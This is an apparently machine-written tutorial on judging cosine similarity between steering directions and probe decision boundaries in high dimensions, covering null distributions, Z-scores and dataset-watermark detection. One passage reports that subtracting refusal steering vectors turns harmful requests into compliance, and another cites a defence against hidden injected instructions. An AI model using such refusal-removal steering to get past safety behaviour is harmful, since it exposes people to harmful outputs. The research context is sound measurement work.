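# Testing whether a learned direction aligns with a decision boundary in high dimensions: random baselines and the meaning of Z-scores

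## Directions, decision boundaries and steering

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and much of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside such networks) consists of looking for meaningful directions among those numbers. A researcher who finds a direction that seems to correspond to sycophancy, for example, may want to know whether moving along it raises a classifier's score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the one in which the score rises. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines very close to zero, so researchers compare the observed cosine with those of random directions and report how many standard deviations it lies from their average. A cosine five standard deviations below the random average can look decisive even when the angle is within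 five degrees of a right angle.

### Activations as points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of d numbers. This list, called the activation, specifies a point in d-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Lengths and angles work the same way in any number of dimensions. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, the activations of interest usually come from the residual stream, which Guda (2026) describes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* as a running state that accumulates updates from layer to layer. After the last layer, a single linear map turns this state into a score for every possible next token.

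The width d is a fixed property of the model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a comparison of 29 models, lists 768 dimensions for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, 1,600 for GPT-2 XL and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger Llama 3 models have 8,192 and 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Models with more parameters are not always wider. GPT-OSS 120B has the most parameters of the eighteen models in Guda's survey but the smallest width, at 2,880 dimensions. Most steering experiments use open models with widths between 768 and 8,192.

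For two vectors v and w in such a space, the dot product v·w is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

### The probe and its boundary

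A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The researcher collects activations from two classes of text, for example conversations in which a model caved in to a user's doubts and conversations in which it stood by a correct answer. Training then finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that the score

s(h) = w·h + b

is, as far as possible, positive for activations h of one class and negative for those of the other. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, fit probes to exactly this contrast by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

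The points with a score of zero make up the decision boundary. It is a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. The vector w is perpendicular to it. Any two points h₁ and h₂ on the boundary both have score zero, so subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0. The unit vector w/‖w‖ is the boundary normal, and it points towards the positive class.

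When people say a direction is "aligned with the decision boundary", they mean that it is aligned with the boundary's normal. The phrase is misleading because, read literally, it describes a direction that lies in the boundary, such as h₁ − h₂, and a step in that direction does not change the score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), an early work on image classifiers, defines the "concept activation vector" for stripes as the normal to a hyperplane that separates the activations of striped images from those of random images.

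The score also gives the distance from h to the boundary, which is |s(h)|/‖w‖ in the units of activation space. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this distance to find the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's label. For a linear score, the smallest change is −s(h)w/‖w‖², which is a step along the normal with length equal to that distance.

### Where learned directions come from

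The other vector in the comparison, the learned direction v, often comes from plain averaging. The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and appended the letter of the answer that displays it, recording the activation at that letter. They did the same with the opposite answer, subtracted the second activation from the first, and averaged over all N questions:

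v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer showing the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

The two texts in a pair differ by one letter, so much of what is peculiar to the question should cancel. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, as Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out, so v is simply the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Written that way, the recipe no longer needs pairs. The refusal direction, in the form that Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use, is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, and the two sets of requests have nothing to do with each other item by item. (A probe fitted to the same examples yields a w that need not point the same way as v. A later section takes up why.)

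Steering means replacing h with h + αv at a chosen layer while the model generates text, where α sets the strength and may be negative. Panickssery and colleagues used a sycophancy vector to steer Llama 2 7B's response to a user who proposed eating only dessert at every meal. The model called the diet a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2.

### What a steering step does to the score

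Putting the steered activation into the probe's formula gives

s(h + αv) = w·h + α w·v + b = s(h) + α ‖v‖ ‖w‖ cos(v, w)

The change in score, α‖v‖‖w‖cos(v, w), does not depend on b or h, so steering with a fixed vector moves the score of every activation at that layer by the same amount. When α is positive, a negative cosine lowers the score.

This is exact for a linear probe with steps of any length, but for a classifier with a curved boundary it holds only for small steps, with the gradient of the score at h in place of w. Kim and colleagues call the dot product of a class score's gradient and a unit concept vector "conceptual sensitivity".

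How far must one go to reach the boundary? Setting s(h + αv) to zero and solving for the length of the step, |α|‖v‖, gives

step length = |s(h)| / (‖w‖ |cos(v, w)|)

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for an arbitrary unit direction in *Genesis Steering*. The step length is the shortest distance to the boundary, |s(h)|/‖w‖, multiplied by 1/|cos|, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the direction and the boundary's normal. Along the normal, |cos| = 1 and the formula gives the length of the *DeepFool* step. If the cosine is zero, no step along the direction reaches the boundary, whatever its length. The formula gives only the length of the step, so α must also have the sign that moves the score towards zero.

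*ARGUS* (2025), a defence against instructions that attackers hide in a model's multimodal inputs, solves this equation separately for each activation. It steers along −w to reach a score of −τ, a safety margin beyond the boundary. The required strength is (s(h) + τ)/‖w‖². If this is negative, the activation is already safe and the method leaves it unchanged.

Now some invented but plausible numbers. Let the model have 4,096 dimensions and the probe a weight vector of length 2. An activation has score 3, which is a probability of 0.95 for the positive class, and it lies 3/2 = 1.5 units from the boundary. The learned direction has length 5 and a cosine of −0.05 with w, an angle of about 93 degrees. Adding v once changes the score by

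1 × 5 × 2 × (−0.05) = −0.5

so the score falls from 3 to 2.5 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.92. Reaching the boundary takes a step of 3/(2 × 0.05) = 30 units, or α = 6. That is twenty times as far as the direct route.

A multiplier of α = 6 is well above the range that Bodin and colleagues needed to steer refusal in Tülu-3-8B, an open chat model of about this width. Their difference-of-means vectors for refusal had lengths between 2.8 and 5.9. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, they could turn the median prompt from refusal to compliance by subtracting between 0.8 and 2.5 times the full vector, depending on which data the vector came from. Panickssery and colleagues also found that larger multipliers degrade the quality of the text. The direction in the example opposes the probe, but at usable strengths it would probably leave this activation on its original side of the boundary.

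A vector's effect on the score depends on its length as well as its angle. If two vectors have the same cosine, the longer one moves the score further per unit of α. Bodin and colleagues therefore scale all their vectors to unit length before comparing them.

### What the minus sign means

Interpreting a negative cosine between v and w requires knowing which class is labeled positive and whether the experimenter adds or subtracts v. Swapping the labels and refitting the probe reverses the signs of w and b, which changes the sign of every cosine with w but leaves the boundary and accuracy unchanged. If cos(v, w) is negative, adding v lowers the score and subtracting v raises it.

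Published sign conventions differ. Bodin and colleagues treat refusal as the positive class, so they subtract their vector on harmful prompts, where the aim is compliance, and add it on benign ones, where the aim is refusal. The probe in *ARGUS* assigns negative scores to the side where the model follows the user's instructions, so the method steers along −w to reach that side. Li and colleagues compare steering vectors with the refusal direction instead of a probe's weights, so a negative cosine means that adding the vector pushes activations away from refusal. A negative multiplier reverses this effect.

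Genadi and colleagues give their labels as 0 and 1, "sycophancy vs. non-sycophancy", which, read literally, makes sycophancy class 0. But they also expect a large positive α to make the model more sycophantic, which only makes sense if sycophancy is class 1. A reader who relied on the label description alone would reverse the sign of every cosine.

### Scores and behaviour

The discussion so far covers only the probe's score, which is separate from the model's behaviour. The researcher attaches the probe at one layer as a measuring tool, and it plays no part in producing the text. After a steering step, the remaining layers transform the altered activation, mostly in non-linear ways, and the output depends on this transformation.

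A probe can classify accurately and still give a poor steering direction, as Genadi and colleagues found when studying sycophancy. They asked Gemma-3 factual questions, had the user express doubt, and checked the model's second answer. Probes on the MLP activations (the outputs of the feed-forward blocks inside each layer) distinguished sycophantic from steadfast replies with up to 97.3% accuracy. They then steered along the probe's own weight vector, which is normal to its decision boundary, so the absolute cosine is 1 and no other direction changes the probe's score faster. Yet the second answers were right 39.6% of the time, against 42.6% without steering and 45.1% when the same activations were steered in random directions. Differences of a few points could be noise, but there is no sign of the intended improvement. The same method raised accuracy to 53.6% when applied to selected attention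 heads, the components that move information between tokens.

The sign of a direction also does not guarantee the sign of its effect. In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour. For six of their seven behaviours, adding the vector raised this probability and subtracting it lowered the probability. For sycophancy, both lowered the probability, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. With only 50 test questions, the drop to 0.60 is weak evidence that adding the vector reduces sycophancy, but there is also little evidence that adding it increases sycophancy.

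Averages also hide variation between inputs. Braun reviews earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which a significant portion of inputs showed "anti-steerability", meaning that the vector produced the opposite of the intended change. By the algebra above, adding a fixed vector shifts a linear probe's score by the same amount for every activation at that layer. The score there cannot rise for some inputs and fall for others, so the difference must arise after that layer.

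### The random baseline

Any set of examples yields a direction, and a cosine can be computed between any two directions. Kim and colleagues recognized early that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a concept vector, though a meaningless one. They therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random images and kept only the concepts whose effect was consistent.

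The corresponding safeguard for a cosine is a null distribution, the distribution of values the cosine would take if a stated hypothesis of "no relation" were true, for instance if v were equally likely to point in any direction. The Z-score is the observed cosine minus the mean of the null distribution, divided by the standard deviation of that distribution. If v is equally likely to point in any direction in 4,096 dimensions, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, as the next section derives. The cosine of −0.05 in the worked example therefore has a Z-score of −3.2.

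A random direction would seldom do that. But this direction also has to be scaled to six times its length to bring one activation to the probe's boundary, and the model may or may not act on the probe's score. The following cases use real directions to examine what a researcher learns about a direction from a large negative Z-score, and how much of that carries over to the model's behavior under steering.

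## Why two random directions are almost perpendicular

The standard deviation of 1/64 in the worked example follows from a short symmetry argument. The same argument gives the exact standard deviation in any number of dimensions.

### Mean and spread

Let w be a fixed vector, such as a probe's weights, and let v be a random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine of the angle between them does not depend on their lengths, so we can replace v with u = v/‖v‖. Then u is a random point on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin, and is equally likely to fall in any two regions of the same area.

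Now rotate the whole space until w points along the first axis, so that w/‖w‖ = (1, 0, …, 0). A rotation changes no angle, and it leaves u as evenly spread over the sphere as before. The cosine becomes

cos(v, w) = u · (1, 0, …, 0) = u₁

which is just the first coordinate of a random unit vector. Its mean is zero, because u₁ and −u₁ are equally likely. For the spread, use the fact that u has length 1:

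u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

The coordinates are exchangeable (relabelling the axes does not change their joint distribution), so their squares all have the same average. These d averages add up to 1, so each is 1/d. Since u₁ has mean zero, its variance is the average of u₁², and the standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, applies this argument to text embeddings of 384 numbers, where the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees on either side of a right angle. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, derive the same variance without a rotation. They draw both vectors at random and expand the squared cosine into d² products. The cross terms average zero because each coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive.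 The remaining d terms average 1/d² each, so the variance is 1/d.

Dividing a cosine c by 1/√d gives the Z-score under this null:

Z = c√d

The same angle therefore gives a Z-score of larger magnitude in a wider model. The worked example's cosine of −0.05 gives a Z-score of −3.2 in 4,096 dimensions, but would give −1.4 in 768, −4.5 in 8,192 and −6.4 in 16,384. The lowest possible Z-score is −√d, or −64 in 4,096 dimensions, which occurs when two vectors are exactly opposite (c = −1).

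### The exact distribution

Working out how rare a given cosine is requires the whole distribution of cosines. *How similar are random vectors in high dimensions?* derives this distribution by cutting the sphere into thin bands. Each band contains the points whose first coordinate lies between c and c + dc. On a globe, this is a ring at constant latitude.

The ring has radius √(1 − c²). In d dimensions its size grows as the radius to the power d − 2, which gives a factor of (1 − c²)^((d−2)/2). The surface slopes, so the width of the band measured along the sphere is dc/√(1 − c²). Multiplying the two gives the band's area, and dividing by the area of the whole sphere gives the density:

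f(c) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) × (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2), for −1 < c < 1

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. It appears only in the constant that makes the total probability 1.

The exponent (d − 3)/2 determines the density's shape, which is very different in high dimensions than in low ones. In the plane (d = 2), the exponent is −1/2, so the density is lowest at c = 0 and grows without bound as c approaches −1 or 1. Every angle is equally likely, but the cosine changes slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so its values cluster near 1 and −1. In three dimensions, the exponent is zero and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In 100 dimensions, the exponent is 48.5 and the density is a narrow bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1.

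A cosine of 0.99 is stronger evidence of a match in 100 dimensions than in three, because it is much less likely to occur by chance. Two random vectors have a cosine of 0.99 or more about once in 200 tries in three dimensions, but with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁵ in 100 dimensions.

For the probability of a tail, it is easier to work with c². Changing variables in the density shows that c² follows a Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2) distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is 1/d, as it should be. The chance of a cosine at least as far from zero as t is then

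P(|cos| ≥ t) = 1 − I(t²; 1/2, (d−1)/2)

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, the probability that a variable with this Beta distribution is at most t². Statistical software provides it. Half of the probability belongs to negative cosines and half to positive ones, so a researcher who predicted the sign in advance can halve it.

Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) used this formula in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* to set the false-alarm rate of an invisible image watermark. Their secret key is a random unit vector in 2,048 dimensions. A neural network turns an image into 2,048 numbers, and the detector reports a watermark if the absolute cosine between these numbers and the key exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold for one false alarm in a million, which by the formula means a cosine of about 0.108, or six degrees from perpendicular.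 At that rate, the 1,281,167 unmarked photographs in ImageNet should produce 1.3 false alarms, and they produced one.

There is also an equivalent form that many readers will know from another setting:

T = c√(d−1) / √(1 − c²)

has Student's t distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. To see why, take d independent standard normal numbers g₁, …, g_d. Their joint density depends only on the length of the vector g, so g has no preferred direction, and g/‖g‖ is a uniformly random unit vector. (The same fact makes the null easy to simulate.) Then c = g₁/‖g‖, and c/√(1 − c²) is g₁ divided by the root of g₂² + … + g_d². Multiplying by √(d−1) turns this ratio into the textbook definition of t.

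This is the usual significance test for a correlation. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) points out that the cosine of two vectors is their Pearson correlation if the entries of each vector average zero. This test has d − 1 degrees of freedom, while the textbook test for n observations has n − 2, because subtracting the mean confines the data to n − 1 dimensions.

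For the cosine of −0.05 in 4,096 dimensions, T is −3.204. The probability that a random direction gives a cosine of −0.05 or lower is 0.00068, or about one in 1,460.

### How good the normal approximation is

When c is small and d is large, (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2) is close to e^(−dc²/2), the normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d. The last column of the table gives the exact number of random directions per million with a Z-score of −3 or below, for comparison with the 1,350 that the normal curve gives in every dimension.

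| Dimensions d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Cosine at Z = −3 | Angle at Z = −3 | Exact number per million at or below Z = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | impossible | none | 0 |
| 100 | 0.100 | −0.300 | 107.5° | 1,152 |
| 768 | 0.0361 | −0.108 | 96.2° | 1,324 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | −0.047 | 92.7° | 1,345 |
| 8,192 | 0.0110 | −0.033 | 91.9° | 1,347 |

In three dimensions, a cosine three standard deviations below zero would be −1.73, which is impossible. The values in the other rows are all below the normal value of 1,350 but approach it as d grows. A cosine must lie between −1 and 1, while a normal variable is unbounded, so the exact distribution's tails must eventually be thinner. Its fourth moment, the average of Z⁴, is 3d/(d + 2), a little below the normal value of 3. The exact density is slightly lower than the normal density at the centre, slightly higher between roughly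 0.7 and 2.3 standard deviations, and lower beyond that.

The normal curve's relative error grows further into the tail, but it stays small at the width of a language model. Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors that successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream, and counted a cosine below −0.1 as one layer partly undoing the previous layer's work. In 4,096 dimensions that cutoff lies 6.4 standard deviations below zero. The normal curve gives a probability of 7.8 in 100 billion for a cosine beyond it, and the exact formula gives 7.0, a difference too small to change any conclusion. In 100 dimensions the normal curve overstates the chance of a cosine beyond five standard deviations by a factor of more than five. This error makes a test more cautious, because an extreme cosine looks more probable than it is.

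### Nearly all of a sphere lies near its equator

The geometric version of this result is called concentration of measure. If the direction of w is the north pole, the unit vectors perpendicular to w form the equator, and those whose cosine with w is near zero lie close to it. The band within 2.7 degrees of the equator, where the cosine is between −0.047 and 0.047, covers 4.7% of the surface of an ordinary globe but 99.7% of the unit sphere in 4,096 dimensions.

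The choice of w made no difference, so almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to any equator we choose. This is hard to picture, but coordinates help. A typical unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has entries of about 1/64 in size, so it is nearly perpendicular to almost every axis. The squares of those entries still add up to 1, so the vector is at distance 1 from the centre of the sphere.

*An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) gives a similar result for solid balls. The radius of a ball with volume 1 grows with the dimension, but in high dimensions about 96% of the volume still lies in a central slab of width 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the ball is about 31 units across.

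Ball also proves a bound on the tail that needs no special functions. For any ε from 0 up to 1, the share of the sphere whose cosine with a fixed direction is at least ε satisfies

P(cos ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−dε²/2)

These points form a cap around the pole. Joining every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere gives a solid cone with a rounded top, which takes up the same share of the ball's volume as the cap does of the sphere's surface. If ε is at most 1/√2, which covers every case of interest here, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²). Volume in d dimensions scales as the radius to the power d, so the cone's share is at most (1 − ε²)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−dε²/2).

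At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.006, about nine times the exact value, but it shows how fast the tail shrinks. Since ε√d is the Z-score, the bound is e^(−Z²/2), so doubling the cosine or quadrupling the dimension multiplies the exponent by four.

### Earlier work, and many directions at once

These results are not new. Cai and colleagues cite Hammersley (1950) and Lord (1954) for the distribution of the distance between two random points on a sphere. For unit vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2c, so the distribution of the distance also gives the distribution of the cosine c. Vitali Milman developed concentration of measure in the early 1970s from earlier work by Paul Lévy. By the time Cai and colleagues wrote, it was folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and they cite Diaconis and Freedman (1984) for it.

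The paper's new result concerns many random vectors at once. If we take the difference between each pairwise angle and 90 degrees, in radians, and multiply it by √(d−2), the distribution of the results approaches the standard normal as the number of vectors n and the dimension d grow, however fast one grows relative to the other. The paper reports that the rescaled density is already very close to normal at five dimensions.

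Among many random directions, the most extreme pair is much further from perpendicular than a typical pair. With 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, Cai and colleagues calculate that a correlation as large as 0.615 can arise by chance. Their limiting formula implies that among 1,000 random directions in a language model's 4,096-dimensional space, which make about half a million pairs, the most strongly opposed pair typically has a cosine near −0.073, or a Z-score of −4.7. A Z-score of that size is therefore not evidence of a real relationship if someone searched that many pairs and reported only the most extreme one.

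### The assumption that does the work

The derivation only requires that one of the two vectors be uniformly random in direction and independent of the other. The fixed vector w can be sparse, trained or chosen by hand, because the rotation carries any w to the first axis. In the watermark scheme of Fernandez and colleagues, the key is the random vector, so the false-alarm formula holds for any image fixed before the key is drawn, no matter how unevenly the network spreads its features.

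Learned directions, however, come from data, so they can violate the assumption of uniform, independent draws. The

 distribution is not uniform when activations vary much more along some directions than others, which a later section discusses. Nor are v and w independent when they share a source. For example, if a researcher computes a difference of class means and trains a probe on the same examples, both vectors will tend to point from one class towards the other, so we should expect a cosine well above the random range. Patrawala and colleagues acknowledge that the two vectors in their own comparison could not have been independent, because each layer takes as input a residual stream that already contains the previous layer's contribution. They relied on interventions for the causal claim.

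Ordinary preprocessing can produce a large negative cosine too. Kopteva collected posts from a social network for AI agents, sorted them into three groups by age, averaged the embeddings in each group and subtracted the average of the whole sample. The three resulting vectors stood at about 120 degrees to one another, which looks like a striking arrangement in a space where random directions meet at 90. She shows that the subtraction produces it. After centring, the three vectors add up to roughly zero, and they have similar lengths. Call the common length a, so that r₃ = −(r₁ + r₂), and take squared lengths on both sides:

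a² = a² + a² + 2 r₁·r₂

This gives r₁·r₂ = −a²/2, a cosine of −1/2. In 384 dimensions, that cosine has a Z-score of −9.8 under the isotropic null. Putting the random vectors through the same subtraction would expose the problem, because they too would be about 120 degrees apart. Matching their lengths to those of the real vectors would not, because rescaling vectors does not change the angles between them.

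## Marked training images: a test where the random baseline holds by design

The isotropic null is exactly right if an experimenter draws one of the two vectors at random and the other cannot depend on the draw. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to test whether someone trained an image classifier on a particular dataset. Before publishing the images, the owner shifts them slightly along secret random directions in a neural network's feature space. The owner can later compare a suspect classifier's weights with those directions.

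### Marking the images

An image classifier of this kind has a feature extractor φ, here a convolutional network, that turns an image x into d numbers, and a final linear layer with one weight vector wᵢ for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest wᵢ·φ(x). Each wᵢ closely resembles the weight vector of a linear probe, but the normal to the boundary between classes i and j is wᵢ − wⱼ.

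For each class i, the owner draws a uniformly random unit vector uᵢ, which Sablayrolles and colleagues call the carrier. Suppose first that the owner can edit features directly and adds αuᵢ to the features of each marked image in class i. When someone trains the linear layer by logistic regression, each class-i image in a training step adds a positive multiple of its features to the class's weight vector wᵢ. The marked images therefore add some of the carrier to wᵢ, which raises the cosine between the two.

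Because the owner publishes pixels, they adjust each image's pixels by gradient descent to move its features along uᵢ, penalising the size of the change to both pixels and features. Sablayrolles and colleagues allowed no colour value to change by more than 10 levels. They also optimised over random crops and resizings of each image, because training pipelines usually apply these. The marks are nearly invisible, and the labels stay correct.

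### Comparing weights across two networks

If the suspect trained only a new linear layer on top of the owner's feature extractor, the owner can compare wᵢ with uᵢ directly. Training a whole network from scratch produces a different feature extractor, φₜ, and its coordinates need not correspond to those of the marking network, φ₀. Even two networks that compute the same function can have their features in a different order or on different scales.

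The owner therefore fits a linear map M between the two feature spaces, choosing it to minimise the average of

‖φₜ(x) − Mφ₀(x)‖²

over held-out images without marks. The suspect's score for class i is then approximately

wᵢ·φₜ(x) ≈ wᵢ·Mφ₀(x) = (Mᵀwᵢ)·φ₀(x)

so Mᵀwᵢ is the suspect's weight vector in the marking network's coordinates, and the test statistic is cᵢ = cos(uᵢ, Mᵀwᵢ).

A poor fit makes the mark harder to find, but it cannot produce false alarms, because M does not depend on the carriers. Fitting M to unmarked images matters because marked images depend on the carriers, so a map fitted to marked images could too.

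### From a thousand cosines to one p-value

Suppose the suspect never used the marked images or anything derived from them. Its weights, its feature extractor and M would then have been the same whichever carriers the owner had drawn, so we can hold them fixed and let only uᵢ vary. Since uᵢ is uniform on the sphere, cᵢ follows the beta law of the previous section exactly, whatever the features and weights are.

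The p-value for class i, pᵢ, is the probability that a random direction has a cosine of cᵢ or more. (The equation in the preprint gives the probability of a cosine smaller in absolute value than the threshold. The conference version has the correct equation.) ResNet-18, the marking network, has 512 features, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√512, or 0.044. Sablayrolles and colleagues report cosines of about this size, 0.04 on average, between the carriers and weight vectors learned from unmarked images.

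ImageNet, their main dataset, has 1,000 classes and so gives 1,000 p-values. Fisher's method combines them into one. If the null is true, each pᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, so −2 ln pᵢ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum over C classes,

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_C)

then has a chi-squared distribution with 2C degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability that such a variable exceeds X.

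This step requires the p-values to be independent, and they are, because the owner drew each carrier separately. The weight vectors depend on each other, since training adjusts them together on every image. But for any fixed set of weight vectors, c₁ depends only on u₁, c₂ only on u₂, and so on, so the cosines are independent.

### Detection results

Sablayrolles and colleagues marked between 1% and 20% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and trained classifiers on the resulting dataset. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the combined p-value, so −4.85 means a p-value of about one in 70,000.

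| Suspect model | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New linear layer on the marking network's features | −38.0 | −138.2 | below −150 | below −150 |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | −4.85 | −12.63 | −48.8 | below −150 |
| VGG-16 trained from scratch | −2.14 | −4.49 | −13.01 | −33.28 |
| Network distilled from a marked ResNet-18 | −1.58 | −3.07 | −13.60 | −34.22 |
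| Comparison method without marks, on ResNet-18 | −1.5 | −6.9 | −24.6 | −65.4 |

At 1%, only about 13 images per class carry a mark, and the ResNet-18 trained from scratch lost about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The test still detected the marks in VGG-16, whose architecture is quite different from the marking network's, though with less certainty.

The cosines behind these p-values can be tiny. With 1,000 classes, X has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 63 under the null. A combined p-value of 10^(−4.85) corresponds to an X of about 2,276. If every class shifted equally, an average cosine of about 0.0065, or 0.15 standard deviations, would be enough to reach that value. A shift that small would not look unusual in any single class, but it is very unlikely to occur by chance across all 1,000.

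These experiments favoured the owner, because the marking network was trained on the same dataset as the suspect network. When the researchers instead used a network trained on ImageNet to mark Places205, a collection of scene photographs, they needed to mark 10% of the images to reach a p-value of 10^(−3.3).

To check for false alarms, they ran the test on two publicly available networks that had never seen marked data and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. Two values are too few to establish that p-values are uniform under the null. Fernandez and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found a close match between predicted and actual false alarms on ImageNet.

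An exact null limits false accusations, but the test can still miss real use. A replication, *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022), found that the test on the weights failed in some of its settings. Sablayrolles and colleagues warned that a trainer who looked for the marking direction would probably find it by analyzing the feature space. Later methods need fewer marked images. *Data Taggants* (2024), which also relies on random keys, reports a p-value of 10^(−59.6) after modifying 0.1% of the training data.

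### What a rejection identifies

A very small p-value means that the suspect's weights depend on the carriers. The owner drew the carriers at random and kept them secret, so the dependence must have come through the marked images. Clinical trials use random assignment for the same reason. When a coin flip decides who receives the drug, a difference between the groups is evidence that the drug caused it.

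The distilled network in the table learned to imitate the outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on marked data. When 5% of the original training data was marked, the test gave a p-value of 10^(−13.6) for the distilled network. A positive result therefore shows that the marked data influenced the model, but not that its developer trained directly on that data.

A randomly chosen mark can still spoil the test if other documents repeat it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer had removed every passage of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in the text than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of articles about Harry Potter. A good mark therefore has to be random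 and uninformative, so that nobody repeats it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random string hidden in a web page's code.

They also explain why the comparison method in the table gives weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. The method uses a model's loss (its error on an image) to guess whether the image was in the training set. It classified about 70% of training images and 38% of held-out images as training images. Its p-value depends on having held-out images that differ from the training images only in being left out. Sablayrolles and colleagues had 50,000 of these for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sound comparison set is generally impossible to obtain for a commercial model with an unknown training set. For example, articles published after the training cutoff discuss different events. A random mark avoids this problem because it is compared with the other marks that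 the owner might have drawn.

### Secret keys in text

Recent work is mostly on language models, where the data owner often can't access the weights and tests the model's outputs instead. One common scheme uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at each position into "green" and "red" tokens. The owner uses a language model to paraphrase the documents, favoring green tokens, and a model trained on the paraphrases slightly learns that preference. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies this to benchmark questions that may have leaked into training data. It feeds the questions to the suspect model and counts how often the most likely next token is green.

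Turning that count into a p-value usually requires an assumption about how the tokens behave. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier work and found that the model, the documents and the key can interact in ways that violate this assumption. They instead scored each model with a million random keys and took the p-value from the real key's rank among them. The next section discusses this kind of simulation.

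In one set of experiments, one of the two keys still gave high scores on models that had never trained on marked text, particularly when training continued from an existing pretrained model. This does not contradict the theory, which guarantees the false-alarm rate over random draws of the key. Once drawn, the key is fixed, so if it happens to give a high score on one pretrained model, it will probably do so on models trained further from that one. Likewise, if an owner tests ten similar classifiers with one set of carriers, the results are not independent.

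Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid assumptions about tokens. Their key is a random set of 250 word pairs. They edit a dataset so that these pairs occur together more often, then generate 20,000 texts with the suspect model and count how many of the pairs are unusually closely associated. If the model is independent of the key, the 250 pairs are a random sample from all the candidate pairs, so the hypergeometric distribution (the law of drawing without replacement) bounds the false-alarm rate for any model and any training procedure. In 60 runs on fine-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the test detected the marked data 58 times at the 5% level, while the green-token test, also restricted to generated text, detected it 10 times.

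### The same formula without a random draw

Other tests use the beta law but treat the network's output, instead of the key, as the random vector. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) computes a p-value assuming that the features of unmarked images have mean zero and no preferred direction. Whether this holds depends on the network, so it needs checking, and the paper checks it with a million images.

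The random baseline does not always hold in these tests. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), which hides identifying vectors of 1,024 numbers in images, uses the isotropic null to set a cosine threshold of 0.148 for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Its own features were consistent with that null on unmarked images after a centring step removed their mean. For a competing method called SS-FM, the cosines of unmarked images had a mean far from zero, so the paper instead used a null distribution fitted to those images. Under the original threshold, the researchers would have mistaken a fixed bias in the network for a signal.

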